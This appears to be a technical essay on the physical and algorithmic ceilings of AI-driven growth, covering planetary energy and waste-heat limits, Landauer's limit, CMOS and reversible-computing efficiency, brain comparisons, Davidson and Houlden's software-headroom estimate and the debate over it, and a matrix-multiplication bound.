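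Balbi and Lingam estimate that this extra heat is at most 30% of the energy generated, but they assume panels that turn all the light they absorb into useful energy. The share is higher for real panels. Suppose a panel reflects 5% of the light and the land beneath it reflected 25%. With 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the panel absorbs 40 watts more than the land did. Binder's design also delivers 40 watts of electricity per square metre, so the added heat equals the electricity generated. The table applies these assumptions to the 6 PW that Binder expects from all land.

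| Source of 6 PW of electricity | Heat added to the Earth (PW) | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fission, 33% efficient | 18 | 10 K |
| Fusion, 40% efficient | 15 | 8.5 K |
| Solar panels on land that reflected 25% | 6 | 3.5 K |
| Solar panels on surfaces as dark as the panels | 0 | 0 K |

The solar figure is somewhat too high, because clouds and air would have absorbed some of the reflected light on its way out. Putting panels on the ocean, which is already dark, or whitening other surfaces could reduce it further. Similarly, a sunshade in space could allow more fusion power by blocking enough sunlight to offset the reactors' heat, though this would leave less light for plants and solar panels. Even if the sunshade blocked all sunlight, the Earth could radiate only about 120 PW at its present temperature, so no mix of sources could supply more than 6,000 times current energy use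 without warming the planet.

Nachtrieb and Smith allow much more. They set the limit where the Earth's surface reaches 100 °C, far hotter than people could survive, and calculate that energy use could grow about 22,000-fold before then. But their calculation mixes two kinds of temperature. It ends at a surface temperature but starts from about 255 K, the temperature at which a planet without a greenhouse effect would radiate the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Starting from the actual surface temperature of 288 K halves the result to about 11,000. They reach the limit in 67 years by assuming that all energy use grows 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres. At that rate, the 12 K threshold is 47 years away. An error in the limit changes the date much less than the amount of energy, because growth is exponential.

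For a model in which people keep living on Earth, a ceiling of a few petawatts to about 10 PW therefore seems reasonable, which is 2 to 3 OOMs above current primary energy use. Reaching the full 3.9 OOMs would require collecting all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that Earth would be 27 K warmer if it reflected none.

### The rest of the Sun's output

The Earth intercepts only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 13.3 OOMs above current energy use. Forethought therefore adds a factor of about a billion (9 OOMs) for solar power collected in space, on top of the gain from covering the Earth in panels. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention a billionfold increase, but they measure it from today's energy use, assuming that collectors catch 0.1% of the Sun's output and turn 10% of that into useful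 work. Forethought's ceiling is therefore about 3,000 times higher than theirs.

Collecting most of the Sun's output would take a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the collectors would need 550 million times the area of the Earth's surface. If they were as light as Binder's panels, at 100 grams per square metre, their total mass would be about 40% of the Moon's. At Mercury's distance, the same light passes through a smaller area, and the collectors would need only about 1% of Mercury's mass. The mass is available in principle, but building this swarm would require machines that can mine a planet or its equivalent, make the collectors in space and keep them working much closer to the Sun than the Earth is.

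It also assumes that the economy moves to where the energy is. Power beamed down from space would heat the Earth just as fusion does, and 21 PW, less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output, is enough to warm it by 12 K. The extra 9 OOMs are therefore available only for computing and manufacturing away from the Earth.

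## Computing hardware

How much computing an energy supply can support depends on how many operations a chip performs per joule. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The energy it takes depends heavily on precision, the number of bits that represent each number. AI developers used to work mostly with 16-bit numbers (FP16) and now also use 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit ones (FP4), which take less energy. Comparing the physical limit for 4-bit operations with a chip's efficiency at 16-bit operations therefore overstates how much efficiency can still improve.

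### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must release heat when it erases information. Imagine a memory made of a box with a single gas molecule in it, on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 without knowing where the molecule is. One way is to take out the partition, so that the molecule can wander through the whole volume V, and then push a piston in slowly from the right until only the left half remains. The average pressure of one molecule is kT / V, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. The work done by the piston, integrated from half the volume to all of it, is

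W = ∫ (kT / V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule ends with the same energy as before, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

No method of erasing a bit at temperature T can release less than kT ln 2 of heat, for the same reason that no engine can be more efficient than Carnot's. Erasure takes the memory from two equally likely states to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which takes kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) point out in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* that experimenters have come close to this limit with bits made from microscopic particles in a fluid. The excess heat in those experiments is inversely proportional to the time the erasure takes.

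Cooling the chip lowers the limit but doesn't save energy overall. An erasure at the limit releases 75 times less heat at 4 K (−269 °C) than at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to room temperature, which cancels the gain exactly. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the limit at 4 K. With a perfect refrigerator included, it would also use five times the room-temperature limit, and a real refrigerator would use more energy than that.

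### From erased bits to arithmetic

Forethought converts Landauer's limit into a limit on arithmetic by estimating how many bits an operation has to erase. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it loses 8, and Forethought allows 10 to cover intermediate steps. Landauer's limit permits 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, which at 10 erasures per operation gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought puts current efficiency at 10¹³ operations per joule, so the headroom is log10(3 × 10¹⁹ / 10¹³), or about 6.5 OOMs.

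Ten erasures is very few. The ordinary way to multiply two 8-bit whole numbers takes 64 one-bit multiplications and 56 one-bit additions, and a normal chip overwrites nearly all of their results. Forethought describes its figure as a limit for non-reversible computing, but a chip could reach it only by undoing the intermediate results within each operation instead of overwriting them, which is a kind of reversible computing.

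### What conventional chips could reach

Nearly all chips use CMOS technology, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging tiny capacitors, losing the stored energy as heat each time. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient CMOS processors could become. It considers 4-bit operations and adds up the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them.

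| Input | Most favourable value | Least favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for the number of switches is based on a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, which gives 30 switches. The upper value assumes that all the transistors switch and that control circuits increase the number by another factor of ten. The favourable value for wires is optimistic, since wire capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

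A third source of loss is leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is idle. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion transistors. Leakage in that many older transistors would use 520 watts. With newer transistors, which have a raised, fin-shaped channel, the total is about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues omit leakage from the final sum.

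Ho and colleagues then drew values at random from these ranges many times and computed the number of 4-bit operations per joule for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵, with a standard deviation of 0.7 OOMs. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule. To compare the two, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for FP16 is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency.

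The paper contains two small errors. It gives Landauer's limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but this doesn't affect the switching range, which comes from other studies. The formula for wires requires squaring the voltage, but the paper's range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule matches the inputs only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring it gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹, with a midpoint of 1.8 × 10¹⁶, almost the same as the 1.9 × 10¹⁶ for switching.

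### Why the two limits differ

Forethought's reasoning implies that a 4-bit operation requires about 5 erasures, which gives a limit of 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. This is roughly 15,000 times the central estimate for CMOS. The difference comes from the midpoints of the CMOS inputs.

| | Limit from erasures alone | CMOS, central values | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits erased or switched per operation | 5 | 300 | 60 |
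| Energy per bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 60 |
| Wires, and the spread of the inputs | – | – | 4 |
| Operations per joule | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 15,000 |

The second factor of 60 comes from the need for reliability. An energy barrier keeps a stored bit in place, and random thermal motion can carry the bit over a barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) per attempt. A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. At 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 42 kT, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁸. Even at that error rate, a chip like the H100 would make about ten errors a second if a tenth of its transistors switched in each of its 1.8 billion clock cycles a second. Raising the barrier by a quarter would cut this to about one error an hour, so reliability requires a factor of about 60 but not much more.

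If the wires used as much energy as the transistors, the result would only halve, from 1.9 × 10¹⁶ to about 9 × 10¹⁵. The rest of the factor of 4 probably comes from the random draws, since the larger of the two energies in each draw makes up most of the sum.

If we take the most favourable value for switching and assume that wires need no energy, a CMOS chip could reach 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, which is still a factor of 60 below the limit from erasures. The last 1.8 OOMs of Forethought's headroom therefore seem out of reach for any chip that dissipates its switching energy.

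### Headroom from the chips of 2026

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models, performs up to 13.4 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations a second at 700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports just over 10 × 10¹⁵ at 750 watts for the chip of the same name. NVIDIA gives no wattage for its Rubin chip but says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of them, which is 2,500 watts per chip, including cooling and everything else the data centre powers. NVIDIA's headline rate of 50 × 10¹⁵ relies on skipping zeros in the data, so the table uses the 35 × 10¹⁵ that Rubin reaches without skipping them.

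| Chip | Power counted | FP4 per joule | FP8 per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | Chip | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.9 × 10¹² |
| Maia 200 | Chip | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 6.7 × 10¹² |
| Rubin | Whole data centre | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 7.0 × 10¹² |

These are peak rates, and real workloads achieve less. Forethought's limit is for 8-bit operations, but its figure of 10¹³ for current hardware is higher than any of the 8-bit figures and fits the 4-bit ones. Starting from the best chip at each precision gives the following headroom.

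| | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Best chip of 2026, per joule | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 7.0 × 10¹² |
| CMOS limit, per joule | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Headroom to the CMOS limit | 2.4 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs |
| Limit from erasures, per joule | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Headroom to the limit from erasures | 6.6 OOMs | 6.7 OOMs |

The 4-bit column is safer for CMOS because it doesn't depend on the assumption that energy grows with the square of the precision. Jalapeño fits that assumption because it performs four times as many FP4 operations as FP8 operations, but Rubin and Maia 200 perform only about twice as many.

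The gap to the CMOS limit is still above 200-fold after three years of better chips. Counting operations at any precision, the best chips improved about 14-fold, from the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule to Jalapeño's 1.9 × 10¹³, but most of that gain came from using shorter numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule, barely more than the H100. This comparison somewhat understates the improvement, because Rubin's figure covers the whole data centre, which might account for a factor of two, and its designers gave priority to 4-bit arithmetic. Still, chipmakers can't repeat the gain from going from 16 bits to 4, because only two more halvings remain before a number has a single bit.

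Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips at fixed precision. At that pace, gaining the 2.4 OOMs to the CMOS limit would take a little over twenty years, and gaining the 6.6 OOMs would take nearly sixty. AI that did chip research could shorten both times.

Operations per joule also leave out most of the energy for moving data. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 4-bit number takes as much energy as nearly 400 of Jalapeño's operations. A chip that uses each number only a few times after fetching it spends most of its energy on memory, so more efficient arithmetic won't help it much. The CMOS limit also leaves out most of the energy for moving data, because it treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical. The equipment around the chip uses power too.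 Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* puts Jalapeño's share of a data centre's total power at 1.18 kilowatts, which lowers its efficiency to 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

For a forecast about existing kinds of chip, 2.4 OOMs is a reasonable central value, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.7 to 3.1. That estimate is probably too low for a forecast in which AI does decades of hardware research, because Ho and colleagues exclude optical connections, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory. The limit from erasures is the better ceiling there, but reaching it depends on reversible computing.

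### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erases anything can in principle use less energy per operation. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that output, and information is lost. A Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate restores all three bits to their original values.

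A computer made of such gates would soon fill its memory with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to clear them without erasing them. The computer finishes its calculation, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs every step backwards until the rest of its memory is blank again.

The circuits have to save energy too. An ordinary CMOS gate loses ½CV² when it charges a capacitance C to a voltage V, however slowly it does so. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, describes the alternative, adiabatic logic, in which the supply voltage rises gradually and the charge flows back into the supply when it falls. Charging through a resistance R over a time t then loses only

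E = (RC / t) CV²

When t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the ordinary loss, and at 200 times RC it is a hundredth. Leakage limits the saving, because it wastes more energy the longer each step takes. The total loss is lowest at the speed where the two losses are equal.

Adiabatic circuits need reversible logic to recover most of their switching energy, even when Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit, is negligible. When an adiabatic circuit erases a bit, the charge has no path back to the supply, so the circuit loses the full switching energy, which Thornton puts at about a million times Landauer's limit.

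The main drawback is lower speed. A chip that runs ten times slower for a tenth of the energy per operation needs nine more chips beside it to do the same work. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices, running ten times slower would save $2,700 in electricity but require $270,000 in extra chips. Much of the $30,000 was NVIDIA's profit, but even at a tenth of the price, the extra chips would cost more than the electricity they saved. Slower chips could make sense in an economy where robots build chips cheaply and have already used up the easy sources of energy.

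Adiabatic circuits also take up more space. Most designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. The circuits also need a power supply whose voltage rises and falls in several staggered phases, and losses in that supply can cancel out the energy saved in the logic. Thornton expects adiabatic logic to be better suited to repetitive calculations than to general-purpose processors. Such calculations would include much of the arithmetic in AI.

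Bennett's method also needs extra memory because it stores every intermediate state. A computer with less memory has to keep recomputing them. Thumann and Soloveichik treat a calculation as a line of steps, with room to save S states at once. A calculation that erases nothing can run for at most 2^(S−1) steps. Room for one more state doubles this maximum but nearly triples the number of moves. With 11 saved states, a calculation of 1,024 steps takes 59,000 moves by Bennett's method.

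The most energy-efficient way to run a long calculation is provably to repeat a block of reversible steps followed by one erasure. Suppose there is room for eight states, and erasing one takes five times as much energy as a reversible step. The computer should then erase once every seven steps. This uses the energy of 2.6 reversible steps for each step of progress, compared with 6 if it erased every time. If the clock runs so fast that a reversible step uses more energy than an erasure, reversibility only wastes energy. However slow the clock, a computer with room for eight states has to erase at least once every 64 steps, so its losses cannot fall below a 64th of what Landauer's limit requires for erasing at every step. More memory lowers this minimum, but no fixed amount eliminates it. The proof leaves out the energy needed for clocks, wiring and storage, so real machines would use more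 energy.

Computing hardware is still far from its physical limits. In 2025 Vaire Computing, a London start-up, tested Ice River, a chip that combined reversible logic with an energy-recovering supply. It used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is a gain of 0.15 OOMs. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives its speed as 500 megahertz, less than a third of the H100's. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, so later chips may do much better. eeNews Europe also reports that the company aims to build an AI processor approaching a 4,000-fold improvement, or 3.6 OOMs. That goal is weak evidence, and of these chips only Ice River has a measured saving.

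Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction, about 35 times Landauer's limit at its own temperature. A perfect refrigerator releasing this heat at room temperature would bring the total to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per junction, close to the central value that Ho and colleagues use for a future CMOS transistor. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, proposes gates that store bits in the spins of single electrons and could dissipate less than Landauer's limit at 4 K, but this is only a theoretical design.

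A modeller can therefore treat Landauer's limit as a ceiling and give little weight to growth beyond it, although physics doesn't strictly impose that ceiling. Getting near the limit already requires most of the techniques needed to exceed it.

### The brain as a check

The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is a working example against which both limits can be checked. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does. Working from the number of signals that pass between neurons, he got a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software.

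| Computing needed to match a brain (FLOP/s) | Implied FLOP per joule | Compared with Jalapeño at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 40 times worse |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 2.6 times better |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 260 times better |

Four bits is about the right precision for this comparison, since Ho and colleagues note that it matches existing estimates for the brain. None of the three values is near the limit from erasures. The highest is slightly above the central CMOS limit, which would not be a contradiction, because neurons are not transistors and work about a million times more slowly. Carlsmith also gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second, which is about the most that 20 watts could support at 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

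This check is loose because Carlsmith estimated how much computation a computer would need to match the brain's abilities, not how much neurons perform, and his range spans 4 OOMs. But if his central value is right, chips nearly match the brain in energy per operation, and the brain is no evidence that hardware can improve by another 6 OOMs. The brain's remaining advantages, such as learning from far less data, would then have to come from how it uses its operations.

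## AI software

Software makes up about half of the 23 orders of magnitude that Forethought expects from the three feedback loops combined, and its limit is the least certain of the three. Thermodynamics limits how many operations a computer can perform per joule, but not how much a program can achieve with those operations.

The performance of AI software must have some limit on any given hardware. A computer's memory has a finite number of possible states, so it can hold only finitely many programs, and one of them must score highest on any given test. But this argument doesn't establish what the highest score is. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the number of ways to fill it has about 190 billion digits, so nobody can try them all.

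Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate the limit indirectly. They measure training efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training computation. They first estimate how much more efficiently people learn than the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible.

### From AI training to human learning

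A person learns for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, before becoming an expert. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central value, that learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade. On these estimates, training the AI takes 10,000 times (4 OOMs) as much computation as the person's learning.

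The comparison is valid only if the trained AI does as much research per operation as a human brain. Davidson and Houlden chose this assumption to match their definition of the AI, which can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that equals 900,000 people. A company with 10²¹ FLOP per second could run the equivalent of about a million people if each needed as much computation as a human brain.

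Davidson and Houlden widen the 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6 to allow for uncertainty about both the brain and the training run. That range is probably too narrow, because Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, already gives a gap of 2 to 6 OOMs if the training run is exactly 10²⁸ FLOP. If the training run could also be ten times larger or smaller, the range would be 1 to 7.

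People learn this efficiently, so at least this part of the estimate has a working example. Evolution gave them a head start by shaping the brain before any learning began. But the human genome holds only about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes, so evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge.

### Beyond human learning

The second step has no working example. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which an ideal learner could beat a person and assign a range to each.

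| Source of further gains | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More training data than a brain receives | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| More relevant data | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Going beyond the best human brains | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
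| All seven multiplied | 7,000–90 trillion | 4–14 |

The largest factor relies on DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which found that a language model makes the best use of its training computation when it is trained on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter (a number adjusted during training). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which play a similar role to parameters, but it takes in only 10⁹ data points in 30 years if it gets one a second. By the Chinchilla rule, that is far too little data for its size. A much smaller model trained on more data could match the brain with 4.5 OOMs less computation.

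Taken literally, that result implies that about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training could produce a human expert, which is hard to believe. Training usually takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so at 20 tokens per parameter this is enough for a model with 500 million parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had three times as many. Language models of that size are nowhere near human experts, so the brain can't be following the same scaling law. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may scale quite differently, but still think it very plausible that brains are undertrained, because animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years.

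The factor of 3 for relevance assumes that a machine-learning expert does focused, relevant learning for at most eight hours a day, while an AI could do it for 24. The upper value of 10 also allows for time the expert spent on poetry and history. The factor for better data assumes that AI could prepare material at least as well as an outstanding teacher and add demonstrations of superhuman work.

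The brain's physical constraints include slow signals between distant regions and synapses that adjust using only local information. Brains also can't reuse one set of weights in several places, as modern AI models can. But computer chips have their own constraints, such as slow access to memory, and the brain's hardware and software could evolve together.

The factor for going beyond the best human brains is based on combining all the favourable mutations found in different people, for a gain of more than 100 IQ points. In Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, doubling the computation in lifetime learning adds about 30 points, so 100 points corresponds to a factor of 10. They support the factor for better learning algorithms by arguing that evolution searches blindly and often misses the best design. They include coordination because AIs could share their internal states directly, while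 people have to use language. But this would improve what a team can do rather than how efficiently each member learns, so it doesn't fit the chosen measure.

Up to 8.5 of the 14 OOMs come from the three rows about data. AI would have to create most of that data itself, which might take a lot of computation. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that much recent progress came from using text that already existed on the internet, and that adding more AI researchers could not repeat this gain. Davidson agreed that the model's neglect of data was one of its biggest weaknesses.

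Davidson and Houlden then cut the top of the range from 14 OOMs to 10, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs from the first step gives their final estimate, 6 to 16 OOMs. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, every value between 6 and 16 OOMs is equally likely. If the errors in the eight guesses were independent, they would partly cancel, and without the cut the total would centre on about 13 OOMs, with a 90% chance of falling between 10 and 16. Davidson and Houlden put 40% of the probability below 10, which is reasonable if the gains overlap or the guesses are all too high for the same reason.

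Davidson and Houlden's estimate starts from an AI that did not exist when they wrote, and they add 3 OOMs for a simulation that starts earlier. The estimate measures how much more capable AI could become with the same training computation. They think there could be much less room to reduce the training computation needed for a fixed level of capability. A reduction of all 16 OOMs would shrink a 10²⁸ FLOP training run to 10¹² FLOP, which an H100 performs in about a thousandth of a second.

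### The dispute over the range

One reader complained in the discussion that the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The paper assigns a factor of 3 to 30 to better learning algorithms, and the reader asked why it could not be 300 or 3 million, since the known physical limits barely constrain it. The reader saw no argument in the paper, even an informal one, for where the limit lies, and worried that people who read only the headline forecast would mistake its formal presentation for evidence.

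Davidson explained that he had asked various people how AI could exceed the brain's efficiency and by how much, and had then asked others to review the answers. He called the factor for better learning algorithms especially ungrounded, since it was in effect an allowance for every improvement not listed elsewhere. He agreed that the range should be wider, and thought that a week of research and interviews might improve it substantially. But he rejected the charge that the paper had no evidence about the size of an intelligence explosion, and gave five examples:

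1. The returns to research, r, may already be below 1, in which case the explosion would be short.
2. Ten OOMs is a large gain by historical standards, more than many technologies have ever achieved.
3. The gap between AI training and human learning could have turned out much larger or smaller than 4 OOMs.
4. Readers can see roughly where some of the factors come from, such as those for undertraining and relevance.
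5. The interviews might have found no large gains beyond the brain, but they found several.

The first two are good reasons to doubt that software will improve by 10 OOMs soon, but they are little evidence about whether it could. The third concerns only improvement up to the level of human learning. That leaves the last two as evidence about the limit beyond that level, and they are much better evidence that some further improvement is possible than that the maximum is 10 OOMs. The critic was therefore largely right about the limit, although Davidson's first two points still support his forecast.

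After the exchange, Davidson added a warning at the top of the paper that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results. The paper's summary now calls the distance to the limit "a massive remaining uncertainty", and the main text says that some of the factors could plausibly exceed their upper values. He also stopped describing the paper as a forecast of "exactly" how big the explosion would be.

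Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the upper end should be higher. Finnveden pointed out that the product of the paper's upper values was 14 OOMs, not 12 as originally stated. Davidson corrected the figure but kept the cap of 10. Finnveden also doubted that 14 OOMs was so extreme for a limit on arbitrarily advanced technology, because transistor costs fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas these 14 OOMs start from the human brain.

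Davidson and Houlden gave one historical reason to doubt that gains will be large. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, but found no examples of much larger gains. Finnveden noted that this measures the fall in computation needed for a fixed capability, where everyone expects less room for improvement than in the capability achievable with a fixed amount of computation. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument, and knew of no data on how much the latter has improved.

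Davidson reran the model with the cap on gains beyond human learning raised from 10 OOMs to 16. The chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one rose from around 15% to about 25%, while the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed. Forecasters who care about the most extreme outcomes should therefore test a wider range than 6 to 16 OOMs. A natural low value is 4, which assumes that AI only catches up with human learning, and a natural high value is 20, which uses the upper ends of both steps without the cut.

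### A proved limit: matrix multiplication

Computer scientists can sometimes prove a limit for a single, precisely defined task. One such task is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which takes up most of the computation in modern AI models. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices uses n³ multiplications of individual numbers, so it needs eight for two-by-two matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen discovered a method that needs only seven, reportedly while trying to prove that eight was the minimum (Quanta Magazine, *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal*, 2021).

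Strassen's trick also works on large tables. Each table is cut into four blocks, and the blocks are multiplied like the entries of a two-by-two table, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this within the blocks brings the total for two n-by-n tables to about n^2.81 multiplications. For n = 10,000, that is about a sixth of the n^3 multiplications in the schoolbook method.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations when n is large. Before the latest results, the best known method had an exponent of 2.371339 and the best proven lower bound was 2 (Alman and Li). Many researchers expected ω to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. On 24 November it published another AI-generated proof, which shows that nothing lower is possible,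 so ω is 9/4.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument for the lower bound. A method that beat 9/4 could be used to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than the minimum size set by a separate proof, so no such method can exist. The theorem also shows that, for any n of at least 2, multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^(9/4) / 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

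The table uses this minimum to calculate the largest possible improvement over the schoolbook method. The last column uses an older minimum of about 2.5n², proved by Markus Bläser.

| n | Schoolbook multiplications | New minimum | Maximum headroom (OOMs) | Maximum headroom under the older minimum (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁶ | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 5 × 10⁸ | 3.30 | 3.60 |
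| 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.05 | 4.60 |

Large language models have layers around 10,000 wide, and at that width the new theorem lowers the maximum headroom by only 0.3 OOMs. Below n = 625, the older minimum is stronger. The exponent makes a large difference only for tables much larger than those AI uses.

The theorem also doesn't show that a practical method could get anywhere near 3.3 OOMs. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives a method that takes O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations, where γ can be any number above zero. The O means "at most some constant times", and the constant can be huge. If it were a million, and ignoring γ, the new method would beat the schoolbook one only for n above 10⁸. A single table of that size has 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill 10 petabytes at one byte each. Until someone finds a method with a small constant, the proved headroom at n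 = 10,000 is between Strassen's 0.8 OOMs and 3.3. Even Strassen's saving counts only multiplications, and chips also use time and energy for additions and for moving data.

The theorem applies only to computing the exact product of two arbitrary matrices. An AI developer can avoid much of that work by using smaller matrices, accepting approximate answers, or finding a model that learns from fewer examples. Even the full 3.3 OOMs would be little more than half of the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 OOMs. The rest would have to come from needing fewer multiplications in the first place, and the theorem sets no limit on that.

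## Materials

Materials can limit growth because they take energy to make, break or overheat under heavy use, or can't be mined in sufficient quantities. The headroom differs in each case. Industry already makes common metals with two to four times the minimum possible energy. The strongest commercial materials reach between a twelfth and a fifth of the strength their atomic bonds allow. A few elements could run short within three doublings of world energy use, unless designers find ways to do without them.

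### The energy needed to make a material

Most metals occur in ores, combined with oxygen or sulphur, and separating them usually takes energy. The least energy that thermodynamics allows for making a material from its natural feedstock is its Gibbs floor, named after the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. For a reaction at constant temperature T and pressure, it equals

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

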